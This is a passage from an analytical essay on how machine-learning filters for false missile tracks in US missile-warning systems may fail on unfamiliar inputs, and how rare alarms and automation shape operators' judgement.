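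| 1% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 a year |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 in about 3 years |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.006% | 1 in about 17 years |

The top row is probably too pessimistic, because developers want many examples of whatever they must not miss. The bottom row may be too optimistic, because ten years of launches at the 2019 rate would supply only about 10,000 real tracks, or more if several satellites tracked each launch.

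Even a large number of real tracks may contain less information than it seems. The rule of three assumes independent cases, but a hundred launches of the same rocket from the same region are close to one case repeated. The rule also assumes that future missiles will resemble past ones. Stengel said that when countries modify their weapons or build new ones, engineers have to add them to the training examples. Until they do, the test result is weak evidence of how the filter would treat those weapons.

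How the developers chose the threshold matters more than any of this. On any set of past tracks, an engineer can guarantee zero misses by setting the threshold just below the lowest score of any real missile. The 80% would then be the share of false tracks that scored below that threshold. Zero misses is evidence about future missiles only if the team fixed the threshold before testing it on tracks not used in training. They may well have done so, since it is standard practice, but the Space Force has not published the details.

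The warning system could still detect an attack if the filter lost one track. Other satellites may have tracked the same missile, the ground radars should detect it later, and a large attack would produce many tracks. If the filter lost 3.6% of missiles independently, it would lose both missiles in a pair about once in 770 times. But the losses might not be independent, because software that misclassifies one missile of an unfamiliar type is likely to misclassify the next one too.

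Asteroid surveys offer some evidence on this, because astronomers publish their misses. *Improving the discovery of near-Earth objects with machine-learning methods* (2025) examines 18 near-Earth objects that a simple filter wrongly rejected between 2019 and 2024. Later observations gave each object at least one further track that the same filter classified correctly, typically by the third attempt. Running a separate machine-learning method on the 18 original tracks did not help, because it rejected all of them too. A missile-warning filter can also reconsider a track as new detections arrive, but only during the few minutes in which the engine is burning.

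### Removing a track or labelling it

Public descriptions of the project differ on what happens to a track that the classifier rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", and McCorvey speaks of "eliminating" false tracks so that operators have less to read and need only make the final decision. According to Stengel, however, the software marks the track as probably not a missile and still shows it to the operator, who decides.

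If the software removes the tracks it classifies as probably false, operators see about 1,300 tracks a month instead of 6,500. If it only labels them, operators still see all 6,500, and the time saved depends on how quickly they pass over the roughly 5,200 marked as probably false.

It also affects what happens after an error. An operator cannot correct a mistake about a track that never reached the screen, although the Space Force could store rejected tracks and have somebody review them later. An operator could still correct a mistake about a labelled track, but would have to examine such tracks closely when, even at the worst miss rate in the table, only about one in 27,000 would be a real missile. It is doubtful that people can stay alert to something that rare.

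The best argument for labelling, or at least for storing and reviewing what the software removes, is that it keeps producing evidence of how often the software rejects real missiles. If nobody checks, the only evidence will be the original test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one rejected track in 100,000 is a real missile, the Space Force would, by the rule of three, have to check 300,000 rejected tracks and find no missile among them. At 5,200 a month, that would take almost five years.

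Sodders and Stengel could both be right. The software might remove tracks with very low scores, label those with middling scores and pass the rest on unmarked. Stengel was also telling reporters about a product his company was selling, and he had good reason to stress that a person stays in charge. The Space Force has not said which design it chose.

In one experiment, satellite operators and software together characterised simulated infrared data more accurately than the software did alone. Ray, Conlon and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*, built a dashboard with a probabilistic classifier, a filter for false data and a tool for comparing a track with past ones. Six Space Force satellite operators used it on data that arrived in real time. The result favours keeping people involved, but the experiment had only six operators,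 and the researchers had trained the system on synthetic data.

### Did the filter enter service?

The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations between January and March 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the start of operational use and said the filter would work on tracks from the satellites in geosynchronous orbit. No public announcement confirms that this happened.

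The Space Force announced other improvements to the same warning system that year. In April 2025, Space Systems Command, which buys the service's equipment, reported the acceptance of new mobile ground stations. Its silence about the filter is only weak evidence that the project was delayed or ended. The filter was a small, $5.4 million piece of software meant to fit into the existing system without disturbing the other algorithms, and the military may see no reason to tell adversaries when it changes how it screens missile tracks.

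### Machine learning that looks for more

The replacement ground system, FORGE, is a much larger project, and its use of machine learning is easier to confirm. It consists of a computing framework, data-processing software, a command-and-control system for the satellites, and relay ground stations. SciTec wrote the data-processing software, which the squadron at Buckley accepted in September 2025. The company says it uses artificial intelligence and machine learning "throughout the stack" (SciTec, 2025). It says this makes the system much more sensitive, so that it detects more threats, including stealthier ones, sooner and tracks them for longer.

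In FORGE, machine learning helps to find faint signals as well as to remove false ones. If FORGE detects fainter objects, it will probably also create more candidate tracks that need sorting. SciTec's announcement includes no error rates for missed objects or false tracks, so it is unclear whether crews now see fewer false tracks than before.

FORGE has also not yet fully taken over the warning that would reach a president. Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, reports that by early 2027 it should begin supporting the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which carries out what the Space Force calls its "no-fail mission". It will completely replace Block 20 for strategic warning only once its command-and-control part is ready. *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the programme's manager expected this in 2028. If the false-track filter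 did go into the older system, engineers will have to move it or build an equivalent.

Officials also want FORGE to combine data from different sources. It was built to take in data from old and new satellites, including the Defense Support Program satellites until their retirement, and later from the early-warning radars. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who oversaw the work, told Sodders that an infrared detection could then be matched with ground radar data.

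In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, asked industry for more ambitious software. It would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. According to DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Each alert should include a confidence score and be usable whether an analyst makes the decision, a person supervises while the software acts, or the process is fully automated.

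Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes DIU's request in the context of missile defence, where crews have too few interceptors and must choose targets quickly. DIU did not specifically ask for a nuclear warning system. Seconds matter less in nuclear warning, because the teams have minutes to state their confidence.

The confidence score could affect nuclear warning more than the speed. A score of 90% is trustworthy if about nine in ten alerts with that score turn out to be real. Engineers can check this for short-range missiles, because crews have tracked thousands of them, but not for a nuclear attack on North America, which has never happened. A high score on such an alert would therefore be extrapolated from other launches.

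A fused score also raises the same problem for dual phenomenology as the data fusion that Chinese researchers propose. DIU's request partly addresses this by requiring vendors to show the software's reasoning and the source of its data. That would help an officer only if the information appeared on the warning crew's screen.

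## Which false alarms get past the filter, and why might they be unfamiliar?

A filter that learned from past false tracks removes new ones that resemble them. The software either classifies the remaining false tracks as missiles or has no similar examples to compare them with. The filter therefore changes both the number and the kinds of false tracks that operators see.

The table shows this with invented figures. The filter is very good at recognising sunlight and fairly good at recognising fires, but it almost never recognises causes that were missing from its training examples. Overall it removes 80% of false tracks, the same share as in the Space Force's study.

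| Cause of the false track | Before the filter | Share removed | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on clouds | 5,000 (50%) | 95% | 250 (12.5%) |
| Fires | 4,000 (40%) | 80% | 800 (40%) |
| Causes missing from the examples | 1,000 (10%) | 5% | 950 (47.5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 |

The filter slightly reduces the number of unfamiliar tracks, but it raises their share of the false tracks on the screen from a tenth to almost half. The real share of unfamiliar causes before filtering is probably far below 10%. If it were one in 1,000, and sunlight and fires kept the same proportions to each other, the filter would raise it about eightfold, to roughly one in 120.

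A similar effect appears in software that detects wildfires from orbit. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) describes a neural network that repeatedly misclassified bright desert land at night as fire. A second program compared detections over several satellite passes. In the published example, it removed every false fire except the brightest, which probably looked the most like a real fire.

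Crews would still dismiss nearly all of the 2,000 remaining tracks. But any track that reached a threat conference would be more likely than before to have a cause that was missing from the software's training data. The crew might still recognise the cause. For example, an officer who had read about a volcanic eruption that morning could identify the hot spot.

### Nobody has recorded a nuclear attack

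Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack. Software that estimates whether an enemy is about to strike would therefore have nothing to learn from. Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, objects more broadly that any deep-learning model for nuclear command would have to rely largely on synthetic (simulated) data.

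Her objection is weaker for a track classifier, which can learn from thousands of real launches. A missile's exhaust looks much the same whether the missile carries a warhead or a test instrument. The logs lack the other conditions of an attack, such as hundreds of missiles rising at once while the enemy jams or damages the sensors. Engineers have to simulate those conditions, or assume that software that works on single launches will also work under them.

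Classifiers trained on simulated data can perform poorly on real data. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories trained neural networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle and tested them on real images. The networks classified only 11% to 26% of the real images correctly. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised accuracy to between 73% and 92%.

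That is a large improvement, but the researchers chose the amount of noise by trying different levels and checking the results on real images. Engineers who simulate a nuclear attack can't do this because they have no real attack to check their results against.

### New missiles and new sensors

A classifier can also become outdated. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American airpower think tank, warned that China and Russia were deploying manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles that the existing American warning system could not track. The main danger is that the system will miss such a missile. But adjusting the classifier to accept irregular flight paths could add false tracks, because it may also accept harmless objects that move irregularly.

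The American military traditionally put its infrared warning sensors in geostationary or highly elliptical orbits, and is now adding them in medium and low orbits, according to AFCEA's *Warning Systems Enabled by Medium-Earth Orbit Are Crucial*. A satellite in low orbit passes quickly over the ground, so a stationary fire drifts across its image. Software has to subtract the satellite's motion, and a small error in this correction could make the fire appear to move. A classifier trained on high-orbit tracks would have had few examples of this false motion.

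Space traffic has a more mixed effect. Falling satellites and rocket bodies can look like missiles, as one did off Oregon in 1979, and companies now operate thousands of satellites that will eventually fall back to Earth. More re-entries mean more chances of confusion, but they give engineers more examples to train the filter on. It is harder to train the filter for changes that are too recent or rare to have produced many examples.

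### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

Data unlike anything in a classifier's training examples are called out-of-distribution inputs. The classifier often gives them a very high or very low score, rather than the middling score that would send them to an operator.

Suppose a classifier uses only speed, and learned from slow-drifting clouds and from missiles travelling at up to 7 kilometres a second. It might calculate the probability *p* that an object moving at *v* kilometres a second is a missile as:

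*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*v* − 3)))

An object at 3 kilometres a second gets a score of 50%, and one at 5 gets 98%. A meteor at 20 kilometres a second gets more than 99.999999%, although the classifier has no examples near that speed. The formula only measures how far an object is from the boundary, and on which side. A real classifier uses dozens of features, and an engineer could easily add a speed limit to exclude meteors, but would have to think of meteors first.

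Classifiers with many categories have the same weakness, because their probabilities must add up to 100% even when no category fits. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied the errors classifiers make when a new object closely resembles a known one, in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. In one test they trained a classifier on photographs of 50 aircraft types and then showed it 50 other types.

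Replacing an older neural network for analysing the images with a stronger one raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%. But it also made the system worse at rejecting confident errors. When the classifier matched an unknown aircraft to a known type with at least 90% confidence, the system accepted the aircraft as known 87% of the time, up from 48%.

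Chen and colleagues' remedy checks whether an image is close enough to past examples of the type the classifier proposes. It cut the 87% error rate to 7%, but also rejected 70% of the aircraft the system should have recognised. On photographs of birds, it cut the equivalent error rate from 44% to 20% and rejected 41% of the known birds. A missile-warning filter that treated so many ordinary tracks as unfamiliar would save operators little work.

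The experiment used photographs, which contain different information from missile tracks, but it shows that better accuracy on familiar objects doesn't guarantee better behaviour on unfamiliar ones. An 80% cut in known false tracks is therefore weak evidence about how the software would handle a new kind of false track.

### How well can software detect unfamiliar data?

Engineers can add a separate detector that scores how unusual each input is. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with 13 others on four standard collections of images. On average, the best version of the method scored an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one 88% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

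When Park and colleagues set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 40% of unfamiliar ones. That share ranged from 31% on the easiest collection to 51% on the hardest.

If a detector performed equally well on missile tracks, and ten of the month's 6,500 tracks were unfamiliar, it would flag six of them. It would also flag about 325 familiar tracks, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. This is the same prevalence problem that affects attack warnings, but it occurs one stage earlier.

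Results on radar data are similar. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a classifier for radar range profiles, which record how strongly a target reflects a pulse at each point along its length. The classifier correctly identified 96% of known targets under several kinds of jamming at once. It scored 90.5% at separating known from unknown targets, on the same scale as Park and colleagues' 88%.

A method that works on one kind of data may fail on another. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests on medical images, one method scored 98.5% at recognising images very different from the surgical video in its training data. Five others scored between 38% and 57%, so some did worse than guessing. One of these five measured the distance to the nearest training examples, an approach that was among the best in Park and colleagues' comparison. An engineer who has no examples of the unfamiliar data cannot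 easily tell which method will work.

Rainey and colleagues used the same nearest-example approach on their radar networks, and it flagged every ordinary photograph and every image of pure noise as unusual. In the four networks they examined closely, it also flagged 16% to 32% of real radar images of the right vehicles. The networks still classified more than half of these flagged images correctly, and they misclassified 8% to 24% of the images that the detector had passed as normal. The researchers concluded that such a flag cannot replace a measure of whether the classifier is right.

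A novelty detector also cannot flag an object that earlier software failed to find. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) examines software that has to find objects in driving scenes before naming them, and notes that the standard scores do not count unknown objects the software fails to find. A missile-warning system could miss a new weapon in the same way. If its tracking software never joins the weapon's faint detections into a track, the novelty detector has nothing to score.

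### Deception and faults elsewhere in the system

An adversary might create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Horowitz and colleagues describe two general methods, which are to design data that a neural network misclassifies with high confidence and to corrupt the examples it learns from. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds tampering with the software itself.

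An outsider would find it much harder to tamper with a warning satellite's data than with an image file in a laboratory, because they would have to change what an infrared telescope detects from orbit or get into a closed military system. A state planning a nuclear attack would have more reason to hide its missiles than to create false ones. A false alarm would be more useful to a third party that wanted two other countries to fight, or to an adversary that wanted crews to stop trusting their screens.

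Faults in computers and communications can cause false alarms without any action by an adversary. A track classifier might have removed three of the seven past alarms from Thule to the Norwegian rocket. Computer faults or test data caused two of the seven, and both would have been among the four that remained, so their share would have risen from two-sevenths to half. Seven cases are too few for a forecast, but the share also rises in the invented table.

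Machine learning could help with some of these faults. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), a non-profit research organisation, describes a tool that searches data on a spacecraft's condition for anomalies and its sensor records for signs of laser threats. It combines fixed rules and statistical models with neural networks. A warning that a satellite was malfunctioning would give an officer a good reason to doubt the tracks it reported. But the tool would not have found the faulty chip of 1980, which was in communications equipment on the ground.

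### When one model combines satellite and radar

Dual phenomenology can expose even a mistake that nobody predicted, but only if the two sensors err independently. If a single model processes the data from both, its errors can affect both results.

In the earlier invented example, where the two sensors' errors were independent, an alarm from both was real about 99% of the time. If 1% of each sensor's false alarms instead come from a fault in a shared model that triggers both sensors at once, an alarm from both is real only 90% of the time. If the shared portion is 10%, the figure falls to about 49%, and the second sensor loses most of its benefit.

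A fused model can also let one sensor outweigh the other. One simple way to combine evidence is to multiply odds. If the satellite data favour a missile by 8,000 to one and the radar data count against it by 20 to one, then, starting from even odds, the combined odds are 400 to one in favour. The screen would show a confidence of 99.75%. If the rule were that both sensors must report an attack, the radar result would have stopped the warning.

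Multiplying the odds is correct if the 8,000 is correct. But that number comes from a classifier, which can be most confident on inputs unlike any in its training data. Requiring separate agreement limits the harm from one wildly wrong score.

Richter and Tom worry that operators under time pressure would rely on a confident fused result instead of checking whether two separate systems agree. They suggest that "dual algorithms", one for each type of sensor, would indicate that China practises dual phenomenology. Such algorithms would show an officer where the sensors disagree, but would not guarantee independence, because two classifiers trained on the same simulated attack could share its mistakes.

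Keeping the sensors separate has a drawback too, because a fused model might recognise a real missile from two faint traces, neither of which would set off an alarm by itself. The Pentagon could use fusion to find and follow objects and still require separate satellite and radar assessments before anyone reports an attack.

### How strong is the case against learned filters?

There is no public record of a learned classifier causing a nuclear false alarm. Saltini imagines a war over Taiwan in 2029 in which a model trained on synthetic data falsely reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles after an unusual combination of a routine drill and strange weather. Officers have no time to verify the report, and the United States launches a counterattack. The scenario illustrates how several failures could combine, but it is not evidence that they are likely to.

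The lack of reported false alarms is also weak evidence of safety. The machine-learning software in FORGE has been in use at Buckley for about fifteen months. Even if the Space Force had kept no false alarms secret, having none in that time would be consistent, by the rule of three, with a true rate of up to 2.4 a year.

There is also a good case that machine learning will make some alarms easier to recognise as false. Horowitz and colleagues set out many of the risks, but also expect that better automation could help operators identify false cues. An article in War on the Rocks considers an algorithm that would give leaders compelling evidence that an alert was false.

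This seems most plausible for natural phenomena. Retraining can enable the software to recognise a previously unfamiliar cause at any hour, including when an inexperienced crew is on duty.

How fast that happens depends partly on how often the software changes. A Space Force official said deliveries of the FORGE ground system might come once or a couple of times a year, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Engineers may be able to update a filter more often, but if they cannot, a new source of false tracks could keep reaching operators for months.

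Engineers could also estimate how often new causes will appear. Good–Turing estimation divides the number of causes that have appeared exactly once by the total number of tracks. If ten causes had each appeared once in 100,000 tracks, about one future track in 10,000 would have a cause not yet in the log. At 6,500 tracks a month, that would be one every six or seven weeks.

The estimate assumes that future tracks come from the same mix of causes as past ones, so a new missile or satellite would make it too low. Retraining would come too late for the first track from a new cause, which the crew would have to judge without past examples.

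## How does judgement change when alarms become rare?

A warning crew has to recognise both a real nuclear attack, which no missile-warning crew has ever faced, and an error by the machine that raised the alarm, which should become rarer if classifiers work as intended. Because attacks are rare, people learn that alarms come to nothing and become readier to dismiss the next one. Rare machine errors have the opposite effect, since people learn that the machine is usually right and become readier to accept what it reports.

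Both responses are reasonable up to a point. In the earlier invented example, a system produced about ten false alarms for every real attack, so an alarm had a 9% chance of being real. If engineers cut its false alarms by 80% without making it miss any more real attacks, that chance would rise to about 33%, and an officer would be right to take an alarm more seriously. But the officer's confidence could be misplaced, because it comes from a record of familiar events and the new alarm may have a cause that isn't in that record.

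Filtering out most false tracks would also make real missiles a larger share of what operators see, which should weaken the habit of dismissing tracks. Alarms of a nuclear attack on the country are different, because all of them so far have been false, and removing some would not raise the share that are real.

### Long watches

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, began laboratory research on rare signals at the request of the Royal Air Force. His subjects watched a clock-like display for two hours and reported when the hand jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports that in Mackworth's experiments a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline,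 while urging people to concentrate had no effect. His subjects had no automated help, so the findings bear only on the rarity of real events.

Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. People may become less able to tell a signal from its background, which is a loss of sensitivity, or they may raise their threshold for reporting one. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a higher threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. People may also stop looking for a while, which would be hard to distinguish from a mixture of the two. This matters for a warning crew because a siren can make an officer look at the screen again but may not lower a threshold that has risen over years of harmless events.

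The decline may also be smaller in real work than in the laboratory. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites research suggesting that it may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, perhaps because finding disease matters to them. Missile-warning crews at Buckley also see several real launches even on a quiet shift, and software does the initial detection. Mackworth's result applies more directly to an operator checking tracks that a classifier has marked as probably false, among which real missiles would be extremely rare.

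### Rare targets raise the threshold

Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so a subject who glanced away could miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that airport screeners and radiologists examine images that stay on the screen until they decide. People still miss rare targets in these tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. Kunar and colleagues report that subjects missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

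Extremely rare targets may be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This may be partly because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

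A higher threshold is a sensible response to rarity if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for harmless images and another for images with a target, and the peaks are *d* standard deviations apart. If a share *p* of images contains a target, an observer makes the fewest errors by raising the threshold above the midpoint between the peaks by:

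ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d*

When *d* is 3 and half the images contain targets, an observer who wants only to minimise errors sets the threshold at the midpoint and misses about 7% of targets, as Wolfe's subjects did. When only 1% of images contain targets, this observer sets the threshold about 1.5 standard deviations higher. The observer then misses about half of the targets, while false alarms fall from 7% of harmless images to about 0.1%. Wolfe's subjects missed only 30% of these rarer targets, so by this model they raised their threshold about two-thirds as far.

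The best threshold changes if a miss is worse than a false alarm. At a prevalence of 1%, it returns to the midpoint when a miss is 99 times as bad. An officer judging nuclear warnings cannot calculate this threshold with any confidence, because nobody knows the prevalence and both errors could be catastrophic.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose on average by 1.8 times the typical spread between individuals, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from harmless images did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. In most of the experiments, the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and few experiments went below 1%.

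Professional experience did not reliably reduce the shift. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a hospital experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Specialists missed 30% of the cancers when the researchers mixed test cases into ordinary breast screening, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancers were common. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe estimates that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. He adds that the researchers selected the cases, so the percentages do not measure the hospital's usual performance.

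Caruso and colleagues also found that the threshold rose further when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people usually learn that nothing was there. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes lower their threshold as threats become rarer, counting milder cases as threats. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change.

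Warning crews find out whether an alarm was real, because a missile lands somewhere and a false attack produces no explosions. All the possible threats that American officers considered in 1979 and early 1980 turned out to be harmless. The experiments suggest that such a history would make officers more likely to dismiss both false alarms and real attacks.

### Do false alarms teach people to ignore true ones?

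In what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, people stop responding to true alarms because they have heard too many false ones. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in data on 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close together, 45% of which were false. Control centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers ignored the true ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference version of the research, found that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close together.

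The controllers could watch the aircraft and form their own opinion, and more than half of their alerts were true. Nuclear warning officers have much less information before an alarm, and none of their alarms of a nuclear attack has been true. The study is therefore good evidence that false alarms do little harm when people can check them easily, but weak evidence about what happens when true alarms almost never occur.

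People with less independent information may respond to an alarm about as often as they think it is right, which is known as probability matching. Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012), in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, gave 60 students a simplified power-plant task. Students who received graded alerts tended not to respond to the lower grade, which was right one time in ten. Past alarms of nuclear attack have all been false, so an officer who matched responses to that record would dismiss every alarm.

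These studies concern how people respond when an alarm sounds. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, calls this compliance. He distinguishes it from reliance, which means relaxing when the alarm is silent. In his account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. A family learns to ignore a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast, but if the detector fails to detect a fire, they learn to check the kitchen themselves.

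Researchers disagree about whether misses or false alarms do more harm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested student pilots and concluded that an alert prone to misses harmed performance. Setting the alert to produce four false alarms for every miss improved both its users' accuracy and their performance on another task. But Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that studies comparing the two errors in alerting systems had found false alarms more harmful. The answer may depend on how much work it takes to check each alarm and how much the user has to do when no alarm sounds.

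A missile filter would probably increase both kinds of dependence. With fewer false tracks on the screen, operators would have more reason to comply with those that remain. They would also have little reason to rely less on the filter, because they might never learn that it had removed the track of a real missile.

### The first error after a perfect record

People can respond badly to the first error of a machine that has always been right. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied this with a simulated industrial process that developed faults. Some subjects had a decision aid, which worked perfectly for several trials and made them faster and more accurate. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis.

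Subjects mainly became slower when the aid disappeared, and their accuracy fell modestly. It fell much more when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Rare errors in a warning system could resemble either case. If the system went blank, as when the aid disappeared, the crew would at least know that it had lost information. A false alarm reported with high confidence is more like the wrong diagnosis.

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. With more automation, people tended to perform better while the machine worked (an average correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34). Their awareness of the situation, which in some experiments included whether they noticed wrong advice, also tended to fall as automation increased.

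The trade-off was steepest in experiments comparing software that only analyses information with software that also chooses an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these comparisons, although that figure probably rests on only two experiments. A missile classifier analyses information and people still choose the response, so on this evidence it should be less harmful than software that recommends a counterattack.

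Most of the subjects were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, because they argue that complex systems behave in ways nobody can deduce from simple ones. The meta-analysis also measured how people took over after the machine broke down completely, which is closer to a sensor outage than to a false alarm. The meta-analysis supports the idea that people in general lose something when a machine does more of their work, but the experiment with the wrong diagnosis is more relevant here.

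### What happens when radiologists check a machine

The best evidence on professionals comes from medical screening, because disease is rare, people increasingly read images with AI, and later tests usually show who was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

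| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions may have created trust that later errors did not remove. The experiment cannot confirm this because it had no group that saw errors from the start.

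People may follow a machine's wrong advice even after being told that it is unreliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes research in which clinicians, including experts, did this with AI advice on chest X-rays. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow its mistakes on difficult cases.

An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than operators of a well-tested filter should encounter. Some errors are much rarer in software that screens mammograms. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography* pooled results from studies covering 447,676 examinations. At a strict setting, one product wrongly flagged about 11% of examinations and missed a cancer in 0.12%, or about one in 830. At a more lenient setting, it missed a cancer in about one in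 5,000 but wrongly flagged 72%.

A radiologist using this software would often see false flags, and so would have good reason to check every flag. But the software's misses would be so rare that the radiologist would get little practice in noticing them. If rarer errors create more trust, radiologists might do even worse on these misses than those in Dratsch's study did on wrong suggestions. No experiment described here varied the error rate to test this.

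Computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on an image, provides the closest test of both kinds of rarity at once. Cancers are rare in these experiments, which should make people reluctant to report one. According to *The message matters* (2024), people reading the images miss more cancers when the computer fails to mark them than they would without a computer, and they report more cancers that are not there when it marks harmless areas. The rarity of cancer therefore does not fully prevent false marks from misleading readers.

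That result is the most worrying for nuclear warning, because in a false alarm a machine also wrongly signals that something rare has happened. But a warning officer might demand more evidence than a reader looking for cancer. Wrongly reporting a cancer usually sends a patient for another test, while accepting a false alarm has much more serious consequences.

### From the laboratory to a warning crew

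Most subjects in these studies worked alone and searched hundreds of images in a row, whereas a warning officer hears a siren, has colleagues in the room and knows that a mistake could kill millions of people.

A siren should remove some causes of missed targets, such as mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for the letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rarer.

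Eye-tracking research summarised by Dewis and colleagues found that people often miss rare targets because they never look straight at them. An alarm should largely prevent this, as well as lapses from daydreaming, because it gets the crew's attention and directs them to a particular track. People also reject some rare targets that they have looked at directly, and an alarm does not prevent that. Still, if Dewis and colleagues are right, the effect of rarity on an alert crew could be much smaller than the large average shift that Caruso and colleagues found.

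Evidence on teamwork is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in order to reduce the effect, including having two people search together. Only inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Kunar and colleagues cite some of the same research but count double reading, in which two people search the same image, among the methods that work.

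The difference may come from whether the two people judge independently. Colleagues at one console can influence each other, whereas the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM assess a warning at separate headquarters. Separate teams would help less against a machine error because both may receive the same wrong result from the same software.

Knowing the stakes can change people's threshold too. Kunar and colleagues asked 40 people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms. Those who first read a passage stressing that the work could help save lives missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral one, without a measurable increase in false alarms. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference with mammograms. Another group, who were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers, missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

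Wolfe argues in Scientific American that people have little voluntary control over the prevalence effect, and that telling oneself a rare target is important does not remove it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that a larger reward for rare targets improved detection, but that prevalence had the stronger influence overall. This is compatible with Wolfe's claim, because importance may reduce the effect without removing it.

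In mammography, stressing the importance of the task pushes people towards reporting a cancer. In nuclear warning, the stakes can push people towards or away from reporting an attack. An officer who fears missing an attack will set a lower threshold for reporting one than an officer who fears starting a war by mistake. Training and orders probably influence that threshold more than prevalence does, and laboratory research cannot predict where an officer will set it.

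The findings that do not depend on boredom are the most likely to apply to a warning crew. A history of harmless events should make officers more sceptical of an alarm, because it had this effect on radiologists during their ordinary work. A history of correct machine reports should make officers more trusting, because experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions even while looking straight at the image. The decline in vigilance over a long watch should matter much less once an alarm has sounded.

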